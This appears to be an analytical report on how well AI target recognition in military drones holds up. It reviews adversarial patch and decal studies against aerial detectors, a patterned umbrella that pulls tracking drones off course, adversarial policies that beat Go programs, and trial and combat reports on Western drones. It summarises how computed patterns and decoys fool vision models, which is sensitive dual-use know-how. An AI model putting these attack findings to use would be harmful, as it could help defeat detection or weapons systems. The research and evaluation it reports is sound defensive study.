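Some opponents compute a misleading pattern against the actual model. Others compute it against a substitute and rely on transfer, meaning that the pattern also works on the real model. Opponents can also use nets, branches and decoys, which don't require a model. Much research has focused on computed patterns. Gupta and Passerone cite studies that rank printed patches and stickers among the most common physical attacks on vision models.

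### Printed patterns against a known detector

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues tried to hide aircraft in satellite images from YOLOv2, a detector whose weights they had. They counted the detector's own reports on the unaltered images as correct, so its average precision on those images was 100 percent by definition. A pattern computed to fool the detector, covering about 1 percent of the box around each aircraft, lowered average precision to 37.8 percent, while random colours over the same area lowered it to 94.0 percent. With patterns four times as large, it fell to 5.6 percent for the computed pattern and 52.3 percent for random colours. A large computed pattern placed beside the aircraft lowered it only to 83.3 percent.

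The team added these patterns to the images by computer and did not test a printed one. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed patterns against a YOLOv3 car detector in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, again with full knowledge of the model. They filmed three cars from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. The table shows how much the patterns lowered the detector's score for the presence of a car.

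| Scene and pattern | Random pattern, on computer | Computed pattern, on computer | Computed pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, 40 m, on the ground around the car | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, 60 m, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

The roof pattern worked about as well on the real street as on the computer. The ground pattern lost about half its effect, and the roof pattern in the car park lost about two fifths. On the street, the score of one parked car fell by about 75 percent in both sun and shade, while the score of another fell by 80 percent in shade and 72 percent in sun. In the car park, the pattern worked best on the only car in the shade, but each car there appeared in only one kind of light, so the test cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the car.

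A lower score doesn't always mean that the detector misses the car. If the score starts at 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector still finds the car after a 25 percent reduction, to 0.68, but misses it after a 49 percent reduction, to 0.46. Du and colleagues printed no random patterns for comparison, so some of the physical effect may have come from simply covering the roof. They computed each pattern from hundreds of pictures of the street or car park where they would use it. An army hiding from an approaching drone would seldom have such pictures.

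*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports new computer results, but its table of physical results repeats the figures of Du and colleagues, whom it credits. The two papers therefore contain only one physical experiment, which Woo and Lee did not replicate. In the new computer results, a computed roof pattern lowered the detector's mAP from 56 to 6 percent, and a random pattern lowered it to 20 percent. Random colours thus accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost, although Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns.

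### Decals on model vehicles

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared each computed decal with an ordinary one of the same size as a control. In simulated aerial images, the computed decals made four detectors miss 3 to 7 percent of the vehicles they had found before, while the ordinary decals made them miss 1 to 5 percent. The difference never exceeded 2.6 percentage points.

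Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes, were more vulnerable. The decal's effect on one of them, SegFormer-B0, depended strongly on height. With the camera pointing almost straight down, the decal hid 69 percent of vehicles at 19 to 30 metres, 18 percent at 30 to 40 metres and 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. It also hid 29 percent of vehicles when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, but less than 1 percent at 50 to 60 degrees and none beyond that. Lighting mattered less, with the decal hiding between 11 and 17 percent of vehicles.

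These results suggest that a roof decal would give little protection against an FPV drone on its approach. From 100 metres up and 300 metres away, the drone's camera views the vehicle at 72 degrees from vertical, so the roof appears at a shallow angle. The pattern may also be too small in the picture. With a 90-degree lens and a picture 640 pixels wide, a pattern 1.2 metres across is only about four pixels wide at 100 metres, too few to show its details.

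Decals also work better when they are tailored to a single picture. When the researchers computed a separate decal for each of 24 pictures, all 24 fooled the network. A single decal meant to work for every vehicle, height and position fooled it in 42 percent of the same pictures. An opponent in the field needs the general version because nobody knows in advance exactly what the drone's camera will see.

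Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal and photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without it, under three kinds of lighting. They scaled the distances to match heights of about 12 to 49 metres. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the range of their simulation, the RetinaNet detector never missed a vehicle because of the decal. It missed one in a closer photograph outside that range.

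The decal may still work sometimes, even though it failed in all 21 attempts. If it worked 13.3 percent of the time, 21 failures in a row would happen about 5 percent of the time, so the reported upper limit is 13.3 percent. The simulated rate of 12.1 percent falls just below that limit. The uncertainty is larger than this limit suggests, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as a single attempt, the limit rises to about 35 percent.

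The model vehicles stood indoors or on a driveway, and no drone filmed them. According to Shrestha and colleagues, an earlier study by Hartnett and colleagues also tried printed patterns against overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat may be lower than previous work had suggested. Shrestha and colleagues also cite Woo and Lee as support for a gap between computer and physical results, but those physical results came from Du and colleagues, so the citation adds no independent evidence. Printed patterns can lower a known detector's score when viewed from above, but the largest effects come from favourable angles, short distances or tests without a fair comparison.

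Defences against such patterns usually look for a suspicious patch and then mask it or alert an operator. Adhikari and colleagues were developing a system that would alert an operator and use the operator's decisions to help improve the detector. Shrestha and colleagues tested no defences, but they point out that testing a defence requires the same comparison with an ordinary decal. Without that comparison, the defence may get credit for fixing a loss that any object on the roof would have caused.

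DARPA has funded work on both attacks and defences. Its GARD programme released a software platform for comparing them and a collection of photographs of printed patterns. A later programme, SABER, aims to attack AI systems in realistic military settings. SABER has apparently not released figures on how often those attacks succeed.

### Attacks on models the opponent does not have

Patterns are usually less effective on a model other than the one they were computed against. Shrestha and colleagues computed one decal against each of two segmentation networks that differed in their main component, ConvNeXt-T or Swin-T, and tried both decals on both networks. The table gives the share of vehicles lost, after subtracting the effect of an ordinary decal.

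| Network under attack | Decal computed against it | Decal computed against the other network |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 15.2% | 6.0% |
| Swin-T | 5.6% | 3.2% |

Between 40% and 60% of the effect carried over from one network to the other. The two networks shared other components, so a drone with an unrelated model might be affected less. Each figure comes from a single attempt at computing the decal.

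The first attack on Swin-T had almost no effect because the researchers' calculation had failed to converge. After they corrected it, the attack worked, though less well than on ConvNeXt-T. Without the correction, the result might have suggested that Swin-T resists printed patterns. Because a failed attack may result more from the attacker's method than from the strength of the model, there is reason for caution when a manufacturer reports that its own testers could not fool a detector.

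*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attack on a drone's tracker can transfer to real drones. It studied drones that follow a person at a constant distance. Such a drone keeps the tracker's box around the person in the middle of the picture and at the same size. If the box shrinks, the control software treats the person as further away and flies the drone closer. *FlyTrap* used an umbrella with a computed pattern to make the box shrink.

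On a drone the team had built, with a tracker whose weights they knew, the attack always brought the drone close enough for an attacker to catch it, crash it or interfere with its sensors. They also tried the umbrella on three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, without access to their models, and report captures and crashes in those tests too. This is stronger evidence than a test on single photographs, because the false box changed how the drone flew, which changed the next picture its camera took.

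A strike drone is supposed to reach its target, so pulling it closer would not protect anyone. A similar pattern might matter more against a reconnaissance drone that follows a vehicle from a distance, or against a strike drone if the pattern shifted the aim point sideways. Xie and colleagues mainly considered tracking within 20 metres. A strike drone flying at 20 metres a second covers that distance in one second, leaving little time for deception to change its course.

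Software can also check whether a target's position and size change plausibly from frame to frame. Woo and Lee recommend such checks because a pattern that works in one frame may cause odd jumps over several, but they didn't test them. The checks can stop cruder attacks, but an opponent who knows about them can design an attack to pass them. Xie and colleagues, for example, designed theirs to produce consistent boxes that would pass existing checks.

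### Disguises that need no model

Ordinary camouflage can also greatly reduce accuracy. In tests by Stein and colleagues, it lowered a detector's mAP by about 30 points. The random patterns in the other experiments unintentionally test the same idea. They reduced detections by between 1 and 5 percent in the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues but lowered mAP by 36 points in the one by Woo and Lee. The two studies used different detectors, patterns and measures, so no single figure describes the effect of covering part of a vehicle.

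Controlled tests would have to measure how often a detector reports each kind of decoy at realistic distances, and such figures are scarce. Russian air bases have also disguised real aircraft, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a given disguise affected a model or a person.

The best-known example of improvised deception comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers in a DARPA project spent six days training a person detector on a group of US Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, they put the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it from a distance undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

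A human guard would probably have noticed a cardboard box moving towards him. The detector had learned from examples of people walking, and the Marines found several ways to avoid looking like them without any computation. The story is therefore good evidence that such blind spots exist and that soldiers can find them.

Scharre's account of the eight Marines is poor evidence of how often such tricks work. He relates it second-hand and gives no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally from the same distance, so some of the eight might have gone undetected without a trick. People also retell the story because all eight succeeded. The Marines had spent days with the engineers and knew what the system had been trained on, whereas a vehicle crew at the front may not know whether the drone above it has a detector.

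Adding a second sensor is a natural defence, because a box or printed pattern that fools a colour camera may do little to a thermal one. Suppose a disguise hides a vehicle from the colour camera 70 percent of the time and from the thermal camera 30 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, both cameras miss the vehicle only 21 percent of the time. But counting a report from either camera as a detection increases false reports. If each camera independently mistakes 5 percent of decoys for vehicles, almost 10 percent of decoys will fool at least one camera. A covering that blocks both visible light and heat would make the cameras tend to miss the same vehicles, which removes much of the benefit. The second camera also adds cost, weight and computation to a cheap drone.

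### Superhuman Go programs

The clearest experiments on an opponent who learns come from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program could calculate how KataGo would respond to any position but could not read its weights.

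Their first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and it exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

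This attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the attacker won 36 of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. Human amateurs could beat the attacker.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of these games, often until one move before it lost the ring. Requiring high model confidence before a drone acts would not help against this kind of weakness.

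The attack also worked on programs that the attacker had never played. Without further training, it won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the recorded games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. An army could similarly use a computer to find a weakness in a laboratory and, if the weakness is simple enough, teach crews a rule for exploiting it.

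KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, which adds examples of an attack to the training data. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 percent of 400 games against the defended program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. One of the new defences alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the board more directly.

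| Defence | Success of the earlier attack | Success of new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | The original attacker never won | 91% with limited search, 56% against a later version with deep search |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Mostly a few percent | 81% with limited search, 42% with deep search |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% with limited search | 78% with deep search |

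The defended programs examined 512 positions before each move with limited search and 65,536 with deep search. For KataGo, 512 was already enough for superhuman play. The attacker that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender won only 4 percent when the defender examined 4,096 positions, so extra computation helped against some attacks.

The defences therefore made attacks harder without preventing them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation compared with finding the attack. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. However, an attacker needs to find only one weakness that still works. The newly trained attacker that won 81 percent of games needed less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into the defended program.

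### From Go to drones

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy setting for building a robust program, because KataGo plays far better than any human, the rules limit what an opponent can do, and better defence need not make ordinary play worse. If simple defences fail even in Go, they are unlikely to succeed in a less orderly setting such as drone combat, where a drone's sensors give an imperfect picture of the world and an opponent can attach almost anything to a vehicle.

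Other differences weaken the comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this is partly because the programs learn mainly by playing against themselves, whereas most detectors on drones learn from labelled pictures. The attackers in Go could also play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of the program. A tank crew trying to fool a drone gets few attempts and may not survive the first failure, though an army that has captured a working module could run many trials in a laboratory.

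The Go experiments show that very high average performance does not guarantee good performance against an opponent, and that withstanding one attack provides little assurance of withstanding the next. But their win rates cannot be used to estimate how often a drone would miss a disguised vehicle.

Experiments on trained drone policies have mostly used attackers with less freedom. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) tested navigation policies with falsified satellite positions that made obstacles seem further away. One policy had been trained against a different kind of attack, which added computed errors to its observations. It flew more smoothly and kept a steadier distance from obstacles than the policies it was compared with. This is encouraging because the defence carried over to an attack the policy had not trained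 against. According to the paper, an attack should not be judged only by whether the drone arrives, since it can reach its destination after passing dangerously close to an obstacle.

Adversarial training can also reduce a drone's efficiency. In *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), the attacker used a copy of the navigation policy to compute misleading inputs. Adversarial training improved collision safety but made the drone's routes less efficient. A longer route uses battery power that a strike drone may need to reach its target.

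*ARMOR* (2025) tries to make such training faster. A teacher policy learns to fly when given information about how an attack is distorting its sensors, and a student policy learns to fly without it. In a simulator, both learned about twice as fast as a policy trained directly against an opponent. Faster training would let developers respond to new attacks sooner, but it does not show that the finished policy can resist an opponent who studies it.

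*ASGARD* (2026) describes the closest parallel to the Go work, an earlier experiment in which a learned opponent interfered with a policy's actions. Further training against the opponent reduced the attack's success without eliminating it.

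## Reports from military trials and from combat

The organisers of a military trial know where the targets are, so they can count how many a drone finds or hits. In combat, nobody may ever learn what a drone missed. Trials therefore give firmer evidence, but the public mostly hears about them from officials, companies and leaks, and seldom sees the full results.

### A US Air Force test with a new sensor

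In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first worked with a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. On the new data, the program was right about 25 percent of the time, though its confidence was 90 percent.

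Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, similarly attributes brittleness to too many training images from one kind of sensor or one viewpoint. Developers of driverless cars can fix this by filming more pedestrians and streetlights from every side, but an air force cannot do the same with Russian or Chinese missiles. Its archives may hold plenty of overhead images but few from other angles. Researchers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones.

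Simpson's account does not give the number of images, the first sensor's accuracy or a definition of "accurate", so the size of the effect is hard for an outsider to judge. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change reduced accuracy most. A large loss is plausible, since the models that Xia and colleagues tested on drone videos lost about half their accuracy or more at steep angles.

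The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is more informative than the 25 percent accuracy alone. If the program typically reported 90 percent confidence, discarding low-confidence reports would have left most of the errors in place.

### A strike drone in light rain

The Kyiv Independent describes a 2025 demonstration at a training field in western Ukraine, part of a partnership between the American company Shield AI and the Ukrainian company Iron Belly. A V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that costs about a million dollars, flew to a civilian car used as a practice target and returned with pictures of the route and of the car from every angle. A cheap strike drone called the D4 then had to find the car by comparing those pictures with the view from its own camera.

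Light rain began soon after the D4 took off. It blurred the camera's view and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes. The operators left the controls alone, and the drone eventually corrected its course, reached the car and swooped over it several times.

The D4 had an easier task than most drones in combat because its reference pictures were recent. They were taken in the same season as the flight, and the route had not been shelled since. Rain on the lens still disrupted the flight. The drone's recovery counts in its favour, and tests on single photographs can't measure this ability, because a drone in flight keeps receiving new pictures and can use them to correct an earlier error.

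In combat, the detour would have put the mission at risk. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers 24 kilometres in 20 minutes. It may run out of battery, the target may drive away, and air defences have longer to shoot the drone down. One flight cannot show how often the software would recover.

Shield AI's V-BAT reconnaissance drone did well in an earlier and harder demonstration, which the company described to CSIS. At a Ukrainian test range in 2024, it flew while seven powerful jammers operated at once. Ukrainian forces then launched it about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located a battery of Buk air-defence missiles. A rocket strike on the battery followed. The drone's software estimated its position from cameras and motion sensors, and from satellite signals when they were available. Shield AI's engineers supported the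 mission in the field, so the demonstration doesn't show how the drone would perform with an ordinary crew.

### Failed trials of Western drones

Press reports in 2025 and 2026 described failures of drones from three heavily funded companies, Helsing and Stark in Germany and Anduril in the United States. All three advertise AI, but a strike can fail for reasons other than the trained model, such as a failed launch, loss of control or a problem in flight. If launch, control, target recognition and final steering each succeed 80 percent of the time, independently, the drone misses 59 percent of the time, although recognition fails only 20 percent of the time.

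Helsing agreed in 2024 to supply Ukraine with 4,000 strike drones. It delivered about half as an early model, the HF-1, and then began switching to the more advanced HX-2. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported on an internal German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025 (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026, *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*). According to the Kyiv Post, the presentation stated that only 25 percent of the HX-2s launched in front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*.

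The presentation also stated that Helsing's drones lacked the components for three AI functions: mid-flight guidance, terminal guidance and visual target acquisition. Espreso reports that five people familiar with the drones told Bloomberg that jamming cut the drones off from their operators. If both claims are right, the jamming failures involved drones without the trained software, so they are not evidence of how that software performs in new conditions.

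A separate Ukrainian document, which the German newspaper WELT described, recorded five hits in 14 combat attempts. Militarnyi attributes the low hit rate to an unstable video link, limited target acquisition and stiff touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes it to Russian jamming. Of these causes, only limited target acquisition could indicate a fault in a trained model, and it could equally mean that the operator could not see the target on a bad screen.

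Helsing rejects much of this. It told Bloomberg that it did not know of the presentation and denied that many HX-2s failed at take-off. The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders* reports that the company called the main source "unapproved and unverified". A German ministry spokeswoman confirmed that the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Helsing says that more than six Ukrainian units have asked for the HX-2, and that the unit that tested it requested over 1,000 more. It claims a hit rate close to 100 percent in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

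Results were better in a later US Army exercise in Lithuania, where 17 HX-2s hit their targets 15 times and narrowly missed twice, according to an Axios report cited by United24 Media. Both samples are small, so the earlier five hits in 14 attempts are compatible with a true hit rate of 13 to 65 percent, and the 15 in 17 with a rate of 64 to 99 percent. Chance alone would still rarely produce such a gap. Combat could explain it, but so could a newer version of the drone, better-trained crews or easier targets.

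Perhaps neither figure measures automatic recognition. A Helsing representative told Janes that the HX-2 could recognise targets automatically but that Ukraine would not use this function, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens.

Stark's Virtus drone missed in all four attempts in British and German trials in October 2025. In the German trial at Munster, one drone missed by more than 150 metres and crashed into woodland, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025). The British trial took place in Kenya during Haraka Storm, an army exercise, in 35-degree heat and torrential rain. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, reports that Stark brought four drones and launched two, and that both missed by a wide margin.

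Accounts of the Kenyan trial differ on when one drone's battery caught fire. Resilience Media writes that it apparently did so in mid-air, whereas The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, reports that it ignited on impact. This matters because only a fire in flight could have caused the miss. None of these reports establishes whether the guidance software failed. According to The Spectator Australia, Stark responded to the criticism by saying that it had crashed "a hundred times" and that this was how it developed its drones.

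Two months later, Germany's top general, Carsten Breuer, said the HX-2 and the Virtus both had a hit probability above 90 percent in recent German tests (Kohanets and Frolova, *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*). A drone with a true hit rate of 90 percent would miss every shot in only one of 10,000 four-shot series. Either Stark had changed the drone since October or the tests differed in difficulty. Breuer was also defending a purchase, and the press accounts of his claim omit the number of shots and the test conditions. In November 2026, two German attack drones passed further live-fire trials, according to the procurement office that is buying them (Höller 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*).

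Anduril's drones have failed in several ways. Two of its Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in November 2025, one after nosediving 8,000 feet, according to Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. In Ukraine, its Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation, as The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports. The updated Ghost X crashed during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025, and the company blamed a rotor. Soldiers from Ukraine's security service found that Altius drones crashed and missed their targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by dev.ua.

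Anduril responded that the press had presented a handful of setbacks as a pattern, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, had earlier claimed that Altius drones destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars" of Russian equipment. Britain, which pays for Altius drones for Ukraine's navy, says the navy is satisfied with them. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing state secrets, according to DroneXL (2025).

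| Drone | Reported failure | Reported cause | Sign of a failed trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HX-2 | Only 25% launched | Catapult | None |
| HX-2 | 9 misses in 14 attempts | Video link, controls and target acquisition, or jamming | Possible |
| Virtus | 4 misses in 4 attempts | Unclear, with one battery fire | Unclear |
| Altius | 2 crashes in US tests | Unclear | None reported |
| Ghost | Trouble in Ukraine | Jamming of satellite navigation | None |
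| Ghost X | Crash in an exercise | Rotor | None |

Jamming can expose drones to conditions their engineers did not plan for. Skydio built its older X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, where jamming was rare. The radio used fixed frequencies, so Russian jammers easily cut the link in 2022. Skydio told CSIS that it had warned of this weakness. A trained model can fail in unfamiliar conditions in much the same way, but more training images would not have fixed the radio.

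### From roadside cameras to drone footage

The combat report closest to a documented case of distribution shift comes from the Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry. The team had to switch from roadside cameras to drone footage when Russia retreated from northern Ukraine in 2022.

CSIS describes both the cameras and the models trained on their footage as less useful after the retreat. These are two separate problems. A camera beside an empty road records nothing useful, however good the model is. A model trained on roadside footage of vehicles may also miss them from the air, but CSIS gives no accuracy figures from before and after the change. The episode therefore shows that the data changed, but the size of the loss in accuracy is unknown.

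The team responded by reorganising its data. Volunteers and private companies helped label the drone footage, following common rules that covered resolution, season and other details of each recording. Developers can use these records to check, for example, whether the collection includes footage of snow before they rely on a model in winter.

The Avengers also built a separate test collection that doesn't overlap with the training data. For a given type of tank, it includes examples in other colours, in camouflage, hidden in bushes and under an anti-drone net. This resembles the stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues recommend. The collection is harder than a random sample of the training footage would be, but it can only include disguises the team has already seen or imagined.

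Drone makers can train their models inside the ministry's protected system and ask for footage that matches their product's altitude, camera and resolution. This brings the training footage closer to what the product will record in use. The team uses several small models, mainly on the footage that people find hardest, such as blurred or high-altitude video. Analysts still classify and record most events themselves.

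The Avengers' software processes video on the ground, so it doesn't have to fit on a strike drone, and its users can check a doubtful report against other intelligence. A drone in its final seconds of flight has neither advantage, so a similar change in footage could do more harm in that case.

### Paint, tyres, shadows and snow

Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russia repainted aircraft and put tyres on them after Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025. She said a drone with machine vision might fail to recognise a plane altered this way because it no longer looks like the image loaded into the drone.

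Stepanenko describes what the disguise could do but gives no example of a drone that missed a plane because of it. Tyres on the wings change an aircraft's surface more than its outline. In camouflage tests by Stein and colleagues, coverings that mainly changed a vehicle's surface lowered a detector's score less than nets and branches did. This suggests a limited effect, though the tests used close-up photographs of ground vehicles. Paint could also mislead a pilot or a satellite analyst, so the Russians may not have aimed it only at software.

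According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, lock onto an armoured vehicle, turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage shows Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but not going after camouflaged targets. In the debris strike, the lock appears to have jumped to the wrong object, though video alone cannot rule out a steering fault or a late correction by the operator. One failure is also weak evidence of how often locks jump.

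Ukrainian developers had similar trouble. In May 2025, after almost two years of testing machine vision, one manufacturer said the technology was still "raw". Terminal guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances, but quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target and to follow one that moved. Some of these problems have little to do with training data, such as when jamming stops a drone before a target comes into view.

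The Fourth Law says its newer software can hold a lock on vehicles in shadow and soldiers under tree cover, where simple image locks often fail. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, cites preliminary results from one brigade, whose hit rate he says rose from 20 to 80 percent. The company sells the software, and the figure doesn't separate flights with shadows or trees from easier ones.

The Ukrainian accounts mention snow mainly as a potential problem. Euromaidan Press explains that a poorly prepared model might make mistakes when snow covers the terrain, but describes no drone to which this happened. CSIS lists snow, fog, rain and darkness among the conditions that can make optical and infrared sensors much less effective, but gives no measurements. Pentagon data cited by Military Times, however, show that the accuracy of Project Maven, a US image-recognition system, fell below 30 percent in conditions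 such as bad weather.

Cheap analogue cameras make detection harder. A Ukrainian programmer who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes less reliable once the target covers only a few pixels, and that good thermal cameras are expensive. A model trained on sharp pictures from the internet may also do badly on noisy analogue video because the images look different. Training on analogue footage can reduce this problem, but it can't restore details that the camera never recorded.

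An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. He said the developers had trained the model on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. The misses may therefore reflect a weak model, poor labels or low-quality video more than a change in conditions. In a report for Radio Svoboda, Kuzakov and Martyshchenko quote an account of the opposite, in which software marks a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see at all. Both accounts can be true of different models, cameras and targets.

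### Longer range and the claim about decoys

The main evidence of progress comes from the CSIS study, which reports that recognition range grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. The longer range lets the pilot lock onto a target before the drone comes within range of a local jammer, which CSIS puts at roughly 200 to 300 metres.

Better cameras may account for as much of this gain as better models. A vehicle at 1 kilometre is less than a third as many pixels wide as at 300 metres, but a lens with a narrower field of view or a camera with about three times the resolution in each direction would make up most of the difference. The same detector could then work at about three times the distance without handling snow, nets or unfamiliar vehicles any better.

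CSIS also doesn't say how many flights or what kinds of target the averages cover, or how often a detector had to recognise targets correctly at a given distance for that distance to count as within its range. A detector that finds half of all tanks at 1 kilometre and one that finds 95 percent could both have a range of 1 kilometre.

CSIS also reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye, because it detects small differences that tired observers miss. This is plausible, since a detector trained on examples of inflatable tanks might learn to spot a seam or an odd shadow, and it processes every frame the same way.

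Other parts of the study cast doubt on this claim. The study describes decoys and camouflage as one of the most pressing challenges for target recognition, since they confuse algorithms as well as people. It reports difficulties with tracking camouflaged targets and describes the AI in use on the battlefield as limited to basic recognition and tracking. Developers also have to keep retraining their models as the enemy invents new disguises. Most importantly, the study reports no test in which a detector and a group of people judged the same real vehicles and decoys. The claim may hold for familiar decoys in sharp pictures, but nothing in the study supports it for a new decoy seen through an analogue camera.

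### Reports from late 2026 and from other wars

More recent accounts of the HX-2 are favourable. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, October 2026) reported rising demand for the drone among Ukrainian units. Channel 24's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг* ("An alternative to Starlink, or marketing") cites Janes, which learned from Ukrainian defence sources that operators had flown thousands of combat sorties with the drone since October 2025. The military praised its resistance to jamming, including around occupied Donetsk.

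These claims appear to contradict the earlier reports about jamming, but Helsing may have improved the drone in between. The HX-2 has a radio channel whose details the company keeps secret, and part of its appeal is that it doesn't need Starlink, the satellite service many other drones use. Demand could therefore be growing more because of a better radio link than because of better recognition. The number of sorties also doesn't show how many drones hit their targets. Analysts at Defense Express, a Ukrainian outlet, cautioned that independent sources could hardly verify the claims.

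Anduril's Altius-600M hit every target in live-fire tests in Taiwan in September 2026, according to OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. The targets were maritime, and open water is usually a much simpler background than a town or a treeline. The summary gives a 100 percent hit rate but not the number of shots. The number matters because a drone that hits half the time would still hit three out of three in one series in eight.

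The American war against Iran in 2026 produced much debate about AI and targeting errors, mostly about software that helps staff choose targets. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics linked civilian deaths to overreliance on AI after the bombing of a primary school in Minab. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, connects that strike to failures in an ageing target database. Outdated records can mislead a planner, as an old satellite image can mislead a navigation system. The strike is not evidence that a drone's camera software mistook a school for something else.

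### Published hits and missing failures

Most public information about drones in combat comes from people with a stake in how the drones are judged. The officials and manufacturers whom CSIS interviewed can describe problems that laboratory researchers would not anticipate, but they may also exaggerate their solutions. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Critics can have interests too. Rival companies compete for the same contracts, and people who leak bad results may be selective about what they release.

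Vendors also present figures that do not measure accuracy. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. He showed pictures of vehicles with a percentage above each one, up to 90 percent for some of the closer vehicles and lower for distant ones. These percentages appear to be the model's own confidence scores. The Air Force program also had a confidence of 90 percent, but it was wrong three times out of four. Testing the accuracy of Hipp's model would require comparing its answers with the true identity of each vehicle, including vehicles it failed to mark.

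Other claims rest on very few flights. ZIR's makers told CSIS that they had validated their visual navigation with a flight of about three miles that returned to its starting point without satellite signals. The flight shows that the method can work but not how reliably, since a system that fails half the time would have a 50% chance of passing a single test.

Several outlets report the HX-2's five hits in 14 attempts, but they probably all rely on the same Ukrainian document, so the repetition can make the evidence look broader than it is. Details can also change in retelling. Military Times describes the Air Force program's 25 percent as its accuracy "in real conditions", which a reader could easily mistake for a combat result. Simpson spoke only of data from a second sensor at a different angle.

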